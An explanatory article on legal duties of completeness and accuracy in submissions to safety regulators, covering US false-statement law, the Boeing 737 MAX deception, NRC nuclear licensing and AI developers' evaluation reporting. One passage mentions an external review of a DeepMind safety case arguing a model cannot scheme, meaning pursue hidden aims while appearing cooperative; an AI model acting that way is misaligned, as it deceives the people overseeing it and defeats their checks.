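# Legal duties of completeness and accuracy in submissions to safety regulators

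## Why safety regulators depend on company evidence, and what the law asks of it

Safety regulators are public agencies that decide whether a hazardous product may enter and stay on the market. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. California, New York and the European Union now have laws covering the most capable AI models. Regulators do little of the testing themselves and work mostly from submissions. A submission is any information that a company gives a regulator, or publishes because a law requires it, such as an application, a periodic report or an answer to a question. Legal duties of completeness and accuracy determine when a company breaks the law by lying to a regulator, misleading it, or leaving something out of a submission.

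The duties of completeness and accuracy matter more in safety regulation than in most commercial dealings, because the regulator usually cannot easily check what companies submit.

### What the company knows and the regulator does not

The FDA does not test drugs. Its guide *How Drugs are Developed and Approved* makes the company that wants to sell a drug responsible for testing it. Manufacturers submit full reports of their studies, and the agency's reviewers use these to weigh benefit against risk, according to *Frequently Asked Questions about CDER* (the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research). Regulators in other industries also rely on companies for evidence. *Private Information in the Regulation of Risk* (2023), a survey of aerospace, pharmaceuticals, industrial chemicals and consumer products across many countries, describes regulators who depend on firms as their primary source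 of information about risk.

Safety regulators depend on company evidence partly because of cost and partly because of the kind of facts they need. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) point out in *Seeking Truth for Power* that a regulator has to know how large and how likely a harm is, what causes it, what a firm could do about it and how much that would cost. After a series of blowouts in Firestone tyres, the federal road safety agency had to work out how far heat, underinflation, the design of the tyre, its manufacture or the vehicle was to blame. Accident counts alone do not settle that, and the people who know most about how a tyre is made work for its manufacturer.

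The company's advantage begins with the tests, because it decides what to study, on which subjects, for how long, and what to record. *Equal Treatment for Regulatory Science* (Wagner and Michaels, 2004) gives the example of a self-designed study of a pesticide's effects on birds, in which the researcher decides which effects to log and later which of those to analyse. If each small decision favours the sponsor, the result shifts toward the favourable end of the range without anyone fabricating data. An outsider could catch this by repeating the study, but few do, because public money is short and trade secrecy often covers the product's composition. The federal database entry for the weedkiller atrazine, which the paper cites, listed nine studies of its toxicity by mouth. The manufacturer, Ciba-Geigy, had conducted eight, and the sponsor of the ninth was unclear.

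A company can also choose not to test its product for harm. Wagner argued in a 2004 *Duke Law Journal* article that firms will generally resist documenting the harm their products do. This limits what the duties discussed below can achieve, because a duty to hand over results does not cover tests that were never run.

Company records also keep accumulating after approval. In *Wyeth v Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered Phenergan, a drug that carried a risk of gangrene when injected by one method. The patient who sued had evidence of at least 20 earlier cases that ended in amputation. Wyeth, the manufacturer, had told the FDA about the first one it learned of, in 1967, but the Court observed that the company could have analysed later cases as they accumulated and strengthened its warning. The FDA was badly placed to do that analysis itself because it had limited resources for monitoring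 11,000 drugs, and manufacturers had better access to information about their own.

Finally, the company chooses what to send. Firms readily share information that favours them, as Coglianese and colleagues note, but the regulator needs the rest as well. Their article opens by quoting a 1950 Supreme Court opinion on an agency's power to get information from those who can best give it and who are "most interested in not doing so". Wagner and Michaels think outright falsification is uncommon, because a single false study can bring criminal and civil penalties and ruin the firm's standing with the agency. But a sponsor can get much of the same benefit by suppressing an adverse result. Reporting favourable results accurately while leaving out unfavourable ones is called selective reporting.

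It is hard to say how often companies hide results, because a company that does it well leaves no trace. The indirect evidence comes mostly from medicine. One review cited by Wagner and Michaels combined articles covering 1,140 biomedical studies and found that industry-sponsored work was significantly more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor. This correlation may arise because companies pay for research they already expect to go well, though Wagner and Michaels count bias in design and reporting among the leading explanations.

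In the notorious case of tobacco, the cigarette companies' own research confirmed the harm from smoking while their public statements stressed uncertainty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history but states that it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. It also states that the laboratories that build the most capable models have the fullest picture of what those models can do and what could go wrong.

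The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more specific about what outsiders lack. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development, and how the model performed on internal evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. They keep much of this private, some of it for defensible commercial reasons. Here, "model risk evidence" means the evaluations, incident records and internal analyses that bear on whether a model is dangerous.

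A company can hand over an AI model more easily than a reactor, but a regulator that tests the model still needs other evidence from the company. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and the people who seek evidence from them, and access to the model is only one. The others include data, records of design decisions, usage logs, and the computing power and software tools needed for serious testing. Models that a company uses only in-house pose a worse problem, because a regulator cannot independently find out that they exist. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the regulator's authority over a system depends on facts such as the amount of computation used in training, but the regulator cannot compel the company to reveal those facts until it has that authority.

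Independent reviewers face a similar limit even when the company invites them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. In this one, Google DeepMind argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while appearing cooperative. The reviewers concluded that outside review can be only as useful as the information, structure and access that the developer provides. They recommended that developers share the evidence they relied on, the known weaknesses of the argument, any remaining doubts, and what evidence would overturn the conclusion. A company set on approval has little reason to volunteer the last three unless it is required to.

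### Four duties

At a minimum, a legislature can forbid false statements. Operators of American coal mines must collect air samples underground and send them to a federal laboratory, and too much dust in a sample brings a citation and a fine. In the 1990s the laboratory discovered that operators had tampered with hundreds of samples. Suspicious samples came from about a third of the mines covered by the law, and more than 200 operators and contractors were criminally convicted, according to Wagner and Michaels. The episode is hard to square with their view that heavy penalties keep falsification rare. An honest sample could cost the operator money at once, while the penalty for a doctored one was remote. A rule against false statements covers this tampering, but it doesn't apply to a company that says nothing or says only true things.

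A stronger rule also forbids half-truths, statements that are literally true but mislead because of what they leave out. Suppose a drug company reports only that 30 of 200 patients left a trial early, although it knows that most of them left because of liver damage. The figure is correct, but most readers will assume that the patients left for ordinary reasons, such as moving away or losing interest. Wagner and Michaels cite a study that found similar gaps in the written reports of 192 drug trials, which did not adequately describe adverse effects or explain why patients had stopped taking the drug. A rule against half-truths requires a company that reports the number of departures to give the reason too, if the number alone would mislead.

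The rule still requires a statement. If a company leaves out a fact without making any of its statements misleading, that is a pure omission, and it is unlawful only where another rule requires the company to disclose the fact.

A completeness duty obliges the company to include every material fact in its submission, whether or not anyone asked. The best-known wording, "complete and accurate in all material respects", comes from American nuclear licensing and appears in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Completeness and accuracy of information* (2013). The argument for going this far is that questions are of little use to a regulator who does not know what to ask about. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in a broadcasting dispute, *RKO General Inc v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to license more than 10,000 radio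 and television stations, each of which came up for renewal every three years. The court held that the FCC had to rely heavily on what applicants told it, so applicants had an "affirmative duty to inform" it of the facts it needed.

It takes a company much more work to make a submission complete than to make it honest. The writers can avoid lying by checking only the statements in the submission, but to make it complete they have to review the information they left out and judge it as the regulator would.

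All three of these duties can apply to a single document at once. A continuing duty requires the company to report new safety findings and correct its earlier submissions after filing or approval. Under United States pesticide law, for example, a company that acquires further facts about unreasonable harm to the environment after registering a pesticide must submit them to the Environmental Protection Agency. Phenergan shows why such a duty is needed, since the amputations accumulated while the drug was on sale and even a complete application cannot include injuries that have not happened yet.

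The duties, from avoiding falsehood to the continuing duty, demand progressively more of the company, but some statutes impose a later duty without fully imposing the earlier ones. For example, a law can require a company to report injuries promptly after sale but require fairly little of it before then.

### Which facts, what state of mind, what sanction

Whichever duty a legislature chooses, it must also decide which facts the duty covers, what a company must have known to breach it, and what happens to a company that does.

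No company can send a regulator everything. A reactor produces more paper than any agency could read, and a company could hide a bad result by burying it among thousands of good ones. Materiality is the test of whether a fact matters enough to the regulator's decision for its misstatement or omission to be punishable. The threshold for materiality strongly affects selective reporting. If it covers only facts that would certainly have changed the decision, a company can tell itself that no single bad result was that important. Cautious companies will submit almost everything if the threshold is set very low.

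Fault is the state of mind that the law requires for liability. It ranges from wilful through knowing and negligent to none at all, which lawyers call strict liability. The required level matters because knowledge within a company is spread among many people. An engineer may have a worrying test result on file that the manager who signs the submission has never heard of. Under strict liability, omitting the result is enough to make the company liable. Under a negligence standard, liability depends on whether a careful company would have had a procedure for passing the result to the manager. A knowledge standard raises the harder problem of whose knowledge counts as the company's, and it can reward a firm for keeping its managers uninformed.

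The main sanctions are fines, criminal prosecution, and loss of the licence or approval. Fines are usually the easiest to impose, but also the easiest for a company to weigh against what it gains by omitting information. Prosecution brings disgrace and, for individual managers, possible prison, but the prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt.

Losing a licence can cost a company far more than any fine, because it closes the business that the licence permits. The FCC refused to renew RKO's television licence in Boston because RKO had not told it that the federal securities regulator was investigating its parent company, General Tire. RKO argued that no evidence showed the FCC had been deceived, but the court held that this was irrelevant and upheld the refusal. The court did not regard the loss as a punishment, because the FCC was deciding whom it could trust with a licence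 in future, and a company willing to mislead it could not be trusted. However, the court required the misconduct in such a case to be blatant, since the FCC had acted without a formal hearing on the charge.

One breach can bring more than one of these sanctions. *Staff Requirements*, which Chilk (1987) circulated as secretary of the NRC, provides for civil penalties and revocation of the licence under the nuclear rule, and leaves the Justice Department free to prosecute as well. A company that may sell its product without anyone's approval has no licence to revoke, so of these sanctions it faces only fines and prosecution.

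### Nine evaluations out of twelve

Suppose a developer runs twelve evaluations of whether its new AI model can carry out cyberattacks. Nine of the scores fall below the threshold above which the developer itself considers the model dangerous, and three are above it. The developer's submission reports the nine accurately and omits the three, and a regulator who reads it cannot tell that the other results exist. The laws described below differ in how they treat this conduct.

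## False statements, half-truths and concealment in US criminal law

Many American safety statutes carry their own penalties for false reports. Prosecutors can also bring charges under section 1001 of Title 18 (the federal criminal code), a general provision that applies to dealings with any federal agency. Section 1001 clearly covers lies, but how far it covers half-truths is uncertain. It covers a pure omission only when another law requires the company to disclose the missing fact.

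### The elements of section 1001

A person can violate *18 U.S. Code § 1001* in three ways. Paragraph (a)(1) applies to anyone who "falsifies, conceals, or covers up by any trick, scheme, or device a material fact". Paragraph (a)(2) applies to anyone who makes a "materially false, fictitious, or fraudulent statement or representation", and paragraph (a)(3) to anyone who makes or uses a document knowing that it contains such a statement. A company that invents a test result and files it in a written report can be guilty under both (a)(2) and (a)(3). Only (a)(1) mentions hiding a fact, so it matters most for omissions.

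The Department of Justice's *908. Elements of 18 U.S.C. § 1001*, archived guidance for federal prosecutors, adds three requirements that apply to every limb. The act or statement must be material and fall within the agency's jurisdiction, and the defendant must have acted knowingly and willfully.

Jurisdiction is rarely an obstacle to applying section 1001 when a company writes to a federal regulator. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man had falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped, and the Supreme Court held that section 1001 applied because the FBI had authority to investigate kidnappings. A report that goes only to a state agency will usually fall outside section 1001, so the state needs its own offence to prosecute false statements in it. Section 1001 also covers statements that are not made under oath.

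Section 1001 requires that a person act "knowingly and willfully", so an honest mistake or a careless omission is not a crime under it. A person acts knowingly if they know their statement is false. The Justice Department used to argue that "willfully" added little to this, and six federal appeals courts agreed. In 2014 the department accepted that it must also prove the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The Supreme Court had read the word that way in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing. These requirements make it hard to prosecute a company whose knowledge is scattered among its staff.

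The maximum prison sentence is five years, or eight if the offence involves terrorism or certain sex crimes. A general sentencing statute caps fines at $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is more. For a large company, only a fine based on gain is likely to be a significant penalty.

### Why concealment needs a duty to disclose

The concealment limb forbids hiding a material fact, but it does not specify which facts people must disclose to the government. The leading case on this gap is *United States of America v. David H. Safavian* (2008), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

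David Safavian was chief of staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property. In the summer of 2002 the lobbyist Jack Abramoff invited him on a golfing trip to Scotland by private jet. Safavian asked the agency's ethics officer whether he could accept the flight, and wrote that his host had no business before GSA. He did not mention that Abramoff had asked him about two GSA properties, or that he had been helping Abramoff by passing on internal information and editing his letters to the agency. When a GSA investigator interviewed him the next year, Safavian again left this out. A jury convicted him of concealment, among other charges, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

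The appeals court reversed the concealment convictions. Both sides agreed that concealment requires a legal duty to disclose, but they disputed the source of Safavian's duty. The government pointed first to the general ethical standards for federal employees, such as putting forth "honest effort". The court found these far too vague. In earlier cases the duty had come from "specific requirements for disclosure of specific information", and constitutional due process requires fair notice of what is criminal.

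The court also rejected the government's argument that anyone who starts talking to an agency must disclose everything relevant, writing that section 1001 does not make people "choose between saying everything and saying nothing". It noted that lawyers routinely advise clients to answer questions truthfully and volunteer nothing, and that on the government's theory a client who followed that advice would risk prison.

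The duty must therefore come from elsewhere. The D.C. Circuit cited with apparent approval a jury instruction from another case that named federal statutes, regulations and government forms as possible sources. So if an agency adds a precise question to a mandatory form, silence on that point, which was lawful before, may become a crime.

Criminal concealment requires a "trick, scheme, or device" under the statute, as well as a duty to disclose. The trial judge had told Safavian's jury that any knowing omission designed to deceive was enough. The appeals court noted in a footnote that this was wrong under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, but it did not need to decide whether the error mattered. A company that fails to send a report may therefore have breached its duty without committing criminal concealment.

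The prosecution of Gregory Craig, a former White House counsel, tested a more specific duty. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do public relations work for a foreign government to register, on a form with questions about that work. Prosecutors alleged that Craig had schemed to hide the timing and extent of his work for Ukraine. Craig, like Safavian, stressed that he had dealt with the government voluntarily. In *USA vs Gregory Craig*, the trial court held that the registration act put him on notice of his duty, and let the concealment charge go ahead. A jury acquitted him in 2019, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Law Journal Newsletters' *Less Isn't Always More* (2019) advised companies that voluntarily report their own violations to check the report for missing facts that another law might oblige them to disclose.

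### Lies and half-truths: Thompson

The Supreme Court decided *Thompson v. United States* (2025) on the distinction between a lie and a half-truth. The case concerned section 1014 of Title 18, which punishes "any false statement" made to influence certain financial bodies, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that takes over the loans of failed banks.

Patrick Thompson, a former Chicago alderman, borrowed $110,000 from a local bank in 2011, another $20,000 in 2013 and $89,000 in 2014. After the bank failed, the FDIC's loan servicer sent him an invoice for $269,120.58, covering the three loans plus interest. Thompson called to dispute it, telling the agent that he had no idea where the figure came from and that he thought he had borrowed $110,000. That was the amount of his first loan, but he did not mention the other two. A jury convicted him, and he served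 four months in prison (Howe, *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on "false statement" charges*, 2025).

The lower courts thought they did not need to decide whether his words were false, because the words were at least misleading. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, since "false" means "not true" and a true statement can mislead. One example from the oral argument was a surgeon who tells a patient "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of those patients died. The Court also noted that Congress had written "false or misleading" into many other statutes, where "misleading" would be redundant if "false" already covered it. Section 1014 therefore does not apply to a statement that misleads by omission unless the statement itself is false.

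The rule protects careful wording less than it may seem to, because the Court accepted that context helps to determine whether a statement is false. Thompson conceded that the same words would have been false in answer to the question "did you borrow $269,000?" Justice Alito's concurring opinion gives the example of a child who has eaten all twelve cookies on a plate and, when her mother asks whether she ate them all, replies "I ate three." She did eat three, but her reply is a lie because in context she is claiming to have eaten only three. Alito saw no clear line between statements that are false in context and those that merely mislead. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether Thompson's statements were false or only misleading.

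The way a regulator words its question can therefore make a half-truth a false statement. The more precisely an agency asks for complete information, the harder it is for a company to defend a partial answer as literally true.

### Half-truths and pure omissions: Macquarie

The Supreme Court had distinguished half-truths from silence a year earlier in a securities case, *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). A subsidiary of Macquarie stored No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping body adopted a rule capping the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil had declined, and its share price fell by 41%.

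Moab Partners, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), the main American rule against securities fraud. The rule forbids untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to make "the statements made" not misleading, so unlike section 1014 it expressly covers half-truths. Moab argued that the rule also covered Macquarie's silence, because a separate regulation, Item 303, requires companies to disclose known trends likely to affect their revenue.

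The Supreme Court unanimously held that pure omissions fall outside Rule 10b-5(b). A court must first identify a statement and then decide whether the omitted fact made it misleading, and a breach of Item 303 is not itself a statement. The Court contrasted the rule with section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which creates liability when a company's registration statement omits a fact "required to be stated therein". Moab objected that the ruling would give broad immunity to companies that fraudulently omit what the law requires them to disclose. The Court answered that investors could still sue over half-truths and that the Securities and Exchange Commission could still enforce Item 303.

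The concealment charges against Safavian failed because no rule required him to disclose. Moab lost its suit against Macquarie, even though Macquarie allegedly had a duty to disclose, because the provision Moab sued under did not penalise breaches of that duty. Penalising a pure omission therefore requires both a rule requiring disclosure of the fact and a provision that penalises leaving it out.

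### What Thompson may change in section 1001

*Thompson* interpreted section 1014, but its reasoning may carry over to the false-statement limb of section 1001. *Can Misleading but True Statements Be Prosecuted as Criminally False Statements* (2025), a post on the legal blog Federal Tax Crimes, raised this question within a week of the decision. *When Is "Misleading" Not "False"?* (2025), an article by the law firm Baker Botts, discussed the ruling's implications for government enforcement.

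A defendant would point out that paragraph (a)(2), like section 1014, uses the word "false", not "misleading". Prosecutors would reply that it also covers "fraudulent" statements, and that fraud has long included half-truths. They have some support from the Supreme Court. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the source of the definition of a half-truth in *Macquarie*, the Court held that half-truths could count under a civil statute on "false or fraudulent" claims for government money. The prosecutors' reading of the text seems better, although courts tend to interpret criminal statutes more narrowly than civil ones. The same argument applies to the false-document limb, which uses the same words.

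The concealment part of section 1001 looks safer for prosecutors because a person can hide a fact without saying anything false. *914. Concealment*, archived guidance from the Department of Justice, interprets the section as covering half-truths where there is "a duty to speak the truth".

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled on a concealment charge of this kind in December 2025. Sabaini was a special agent with the Department of Homeland Security, and according to the opinion on FindLaw, prosecutors charged him with leaving information off his agency's forms to protect a man named Howard. The missing information was an unauthorised drug transaction, which mattered to the agency's decision to use Howard as an informant. Casemine's commentary *United States v. Sabaini* reports that the court refused to extend *Thompson* to the concealment limb, because that limb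 expressly criminalises hiding material facts. The court upheld the conviction, as the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Sabaini* (2025) records.

Six months later the same court, the Seventh Circuit, faced a related argument in *United States of America v. Anne Pramaggiore and Michael F. McClain* (2026). Pramaggiore had run Commonwealth Edison, an Illinois electricity company, and McClain was its lobbyist. Prosecutors alleged that the company paid over $1.3 million to associates of a powerful state politician, often for no work, through contracts and invoices that did not name the associates. The charges included falsifying company records. After *Thompson*, the defendants argued that the records were at most misleading.

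The Seventh Circuit threw out the convictions on other grounds, because the jury may have relied on a theory of bribery that the Supreme Court had since rejected. But it rejected the argument that the documents could not be called falsified, and it allowed the government to try the pair again. A former prosecutor interviewed by Law360 (2026) stressed that the court had found "more than sufficient" evidence of false records. The case is weaker authority on omissions than it first appears, because one contract amendment contained an ordinary lie. It gave a contractor's expanded role as the reason for another $5,000, when he had allegedly done no work at all.

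Neither ruling decided how *Thompson* affects the false-statement limb. Prosecutors who can prove only a half-truth can sometimes charge obstruction of an agency's proceedings instead. The D.C. Circuit observed in Safavian's case that literal truth may not be a complete defence to obstruction, since Congress defined that crime to include misleading statements and withholding information.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

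In the most prominent recent American case of a manufacturer deceiving a safety regulator, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States under section 371 of Title 18 and did not charge it under section 1001.

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had larger engines than the older 737, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judged whether the aircraft was airworthy. A separate part of the FAA, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need.

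Boeing wanted the evaluators to require only training that pilots could do on a computer. Simulator sessions would have taken its customers' time and money. The House Transportation Committee investigated and found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to switch on only in a sharp, high-speed turn that an airliner would hardly ever make, and the evaluators understood it that way. Boeing then extended it to much lower speeds, including those shortly after take-off and before landing. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the MAX, handled Boeing's dealings with the evaluators. In November 2016, after a simulator session, he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

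Boeing later admitted that neither man corrected the evaluators' understanding. In January 2017 Forkner reminded the evaluators to delete MCAS from their draft report, saying it operated far outside normal flight. The final report that July required only computer-based training and did not mention MCAS, and neither did pilots' manuals in the United States.

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The evaluators learned only afterwards that MCAS could operate at low speed. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 more. In both accidents a faulty sensor reading had led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

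Section 371 makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire "to defraud the United States, or any agency thereof", if one of them takes some step towards it. The maximum prison sentence is five years, as under section 1001. The government need not have lost any money. Since *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924), defrauding the government has included obstructing one of its lawful functions by deceit or other dishonest means. Prosecutors can therefore rely on a whole course of dealing instead of finding one false sentence. This helped in the Boeing case, in which the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the evaluators through "misleading statements, half-truths, and omissions".

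Boeing made that admission in a deferred prosecution agreement in January 2021. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but suspend it, then drop it if the company meets the terms. The payments totalled just over $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the families of the dead and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty equalled Boeing's estimated savings from avoiding simulator training.

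The agreement also recorded, in Boeing's favour, that other employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the wider range of MCAS. The FAA staff who set the training requirements did not have this information.

Prosecutors charged only one individual, Forkner. They accused him of wire fraud, on the theory that deceiving the FAA had cheated Boeing's airline customers out of money, and of fraud involving aircraft parts. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the aircraft-parts counts before trial. Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change, that his messages were complaints about a faulty simulator, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas acquitted him in less than two hours. Jurors give no reasons, and wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so the verdict did not settle whether anyone had deceived the FAA. Boeing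 remained bound by its admission about Forkner despite his acquittal.

In the case against Boeing itself, O'Connor found in October 2022 that the 346 people would not have died without the conspiracy, and therefore ruled that their families were legally victims of Boeing's crime. In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud.

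Boeing then agreed to plead guilty to the original charge. Under the deal, it would have paid another $243.6 million, spent at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accepted an independent monitor for three years. O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. He objected to the court's small role in choosing and overseeing the monitor, and to a provision on diversity in the monitor's selection.

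In May 2025 the department, under a new administration, made a non-prosecution agreement instead, which required no guilty plea. Boeing committed about $1.1 billion in new money: $243.6 million in penalties, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for compliance and safety. Boeing would hire a consultant in place of the monitor. Many of the families objected. In November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the charge at the government's request, writing that he did not think dismissal served the public interest but that he lacked the authority to refuse. Boeing had admitted the conspiracy, but no court had convicted the company or any of its employees.

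### The disclosure duty that Congress added

Congress had changed the law before prosecutors charged Boeing. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 directs the FAA to require "safety critical information" from any company that holds or seeks approval for the design of a large airliner. The company must describe the functions and possible failures of any system that, like MCAS, changes the aircraft's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. It must also disclose any failure it expects would be hazardous or catastrophic, and any handling problem that would violate the rules without software to correct it.

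The act also imposes a continuing duty on the company to tell the FAA about any new discovery or design change that would materially alter what it has submitted. Boeing's extension of MCAS to low speeds would be an obvious example. Flight manuals must now describe systems like MCAS and explain how the crew should respond when one fails.

A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared with the estimated $243.6 million that Boeing saved. The act may matter more for its effect on section 1001, because it creates a specific legal requirement to disclose specific information, which the prosecutors in Safavian's case could not find. An employee who schemed to hide a system like MCAS from the FAA today could face a concealment charge even if every sentence in the submission were true.

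The act would not have solved the whole problem, because it requires the company to give the information to the FAA, and Boeing had given it to some of the FAA's staff. The requirement for flight manuals helps more, because it gives pilots the information whatever the agency does with it. Congress also wrote its list after two crashes had shown what belonged on it, and legislators regulating a newer technology may not know which facts to name.

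### Nine evaluations out of twelve under section 1001

Suppose the AI developer that ran twelve cyberattack evaluations sends a federal agency its report of the nine reassuring ones. If no law requires it to disclose the other three, the concealment limb does not apply, even if the omission was deliberate. Prosecutors would have to use the false-statement or false-document limb, and all nine scores are true. They could argue that the report is false in context, like the child's "I ate three". That argument would be strong if the agency had asked for every result or the report claimed to cover all the developer's tests, and weak if the developer had labelled its results as a selection. If the argument failed, prosecutors would have to persuade a court that a half-truth is "fraudulent", which is unsettled after *Thompson*. If a law required the developer to submit every evaluation of dangerous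 capabilities, it would have a specific duty to disclose the three missing scores, and the concealment limb could apply. Prosecutors would still need to prove that the scores were material, that someone had used a trick or scheme to hide them, perhaps by relabelling the three tests as practice runs, and that this person knew that doing so was unlawful.

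## Completeness: the nuclear licensing rule

American nuclear law penalises omissions that section 1001 does not cover. A company that seeks or holds a reactor licence must give the NRC complete information, and the NRC can fine it for leaving out a material fact even if the company believed its submission was accurate. The NRC established this duty in 1976 by interpreting the words "material false statement" in the Atomic Energy Act. In 1987 it wrote the duty into a regulation, 10 CFR 50.9.

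### The fault at North Anna

In the late 1960s the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) sought permission to build four reactors at North Anna, in Louisa County, Virginia. Its submissions had to describe the site's geology, because movement along an active fault could damage a reactor. In 1970 a local geology professor warned VEPCO's resident engineer that the site showed serious faulting. The engineer did not see why this mattered and did not tell his superiors, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *VEPCO at Fault* (1975).

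VEPCO began its own study of the fault in April 1973. About a week later it filed a safety report on the first two reactors, stating that "faulting of rock at this site is neither known nor is it suspected". That August a citizens' group, the North Anna Environmental Coalition, asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, to reopen the licensing proceedings. Geologists then confirmed that a fault ran through the excavations for all four reactors. In June 1974 the agency concluded that the fault was inactive and posed no danger, and let construction continue.

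The agency investigated VEPCO's statements separately. The Coalition had alleged 24 false statements, and the parties agreed to narrow the list to 19. A licensing board, a three-member panel within the agency, found that 12 were proved. In September 1975 it fined VEPCO $60,000, the maximum of $5,000 for each. No nuclear company had previously paid more than $5,000 in total.

After further appeals within the NRC, its commissioners decided in 1976 that VEPCO had made seven material false statements, and the penalty fell to $32,500. The omissions they considered included VEPCO's failure to present evidence of suspected faulting at its construction permit hearings and to hand over reports by its own geology consultant. VEPCO went to court to overturn the penalty, and the Coalition went to court to increase it. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the NRC's decision in full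 in *Virginia Electric and Power Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978).

### Why silence counted as a false statement

Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC revoke a licence for "any material false statement in the application", and section 234 lets it impose fines. VEPCO argued in its defence that it had believed its statements when it made them. Everyone involved accepted that it had, and nobody claimed that it had meant to deceive the agency.

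The commissioners held that this did not matter, because section 186 does not require a company to know that its statement is false. The licensing board had conceded that a penalty cannot deter an innocent act, but thought that it can deter ignorance, because a company that faces strict liability will work harder to collect and check the facts. The board also refused to let VEPCO rely on the engineer's silence, reasoning that the statute's safety purposes could fail if a company could escape liability because its employees or contractors had not passed on what they knew.

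The commissioners justified the penalties for omissions by saying that the agency needed "true and full information" to do its job. They wrote that "silence regarding issues of major importance to licensing decisions" fell readily within the phrase "material false statement". A fact was material if a reasonable member of the NRC's staff should consider it in their work. VEPCO could therefore be liable even though the fault turned out to be harmless, because the NRC had to examine the evidence and reach that conclusion itself.

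However, the commissioners cleared VEPCO on 12 charges, two of which concerned a consultant's opinion. The consultant sincerely held the opinion and had investigated the site with reasonable care. The Fourth Circuit added that nothing in the record suggested the NRC would excuse an opinion that was not genuine, or a false statement presented as an opinion. So a company was strictly liable for its facts but had some protection for honest and careful expert judgment. This protection matters in practice because much of a safety submission consists of judgments about what the data mean.

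The Fourth Circuit called the commissioners' interpretation "stringent" but found it consistent with the act's history and the NRC's task of protecting the public. The interpretation stretches ordinary English, since people do not usually call silence a statement. A court might not accept it today, because *Macquarie* sharply distinguished silence from misleading statements, although under a different law, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

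The same conduct did not lead to a criminal case. POGO, a campaign group that monitors the federal government, later published a May 1977 Justice Department memorandum about a criminal investigation of VEPCO. Its title, which the Fourth Circuit quoted in a footnote, shows that it recommended against prosecution under section 1001. Prosecutors would in any case have struggled to prove that VEPCO acted knowingly and willfully, because every party to the civil case agreed that it had not.

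The fine was tiny compared with the roughly $600 million that VEPCO had already invested at North Anna. The licensing board had declined to suspend or revoke the construction permits because the fault was inactive, the public would need the electricity, and VEPCO had not set out to break the law. The Environmental Law Reporter found these reasons weak. It argued that the NRC needs adverse evidence early to judge a site for itself, and that a company damages this process by withholding evidence, whatever that evidence turns out to mean. It suspected that the board's real reason was the cost of delay. VEPCO had announced that it would pass any fine on to its customers, but the board forbade it.

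### The 1987 rule

After 1976 the NRC used the label "material false statement" for a wide range of conduct. When a member of Congress asked about the policy in October 1986, the NRC sent a list of every case and marked each one as a written statement, an oral statement or an omission. Some of these failures were deliberate and others were innocent mistakes.

The commissioners used the notice for the 1987 rule, which Chilk circulated with their edits, to explain why they wanted to change this. Most people hear "material false statement" as an accusation of lying. The commissioners thought that fear of the label might discourage companies from providing information at all, which would defeat the purpose of the policy. They therefore decided to reserve the label for egregious cases, such as a written statement that a company knows to be incomplete. Some commenters objected that a harsh label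 gave companies a reason to report promptly and fully. The commissioners replied that they could still impose every sanction without the label.

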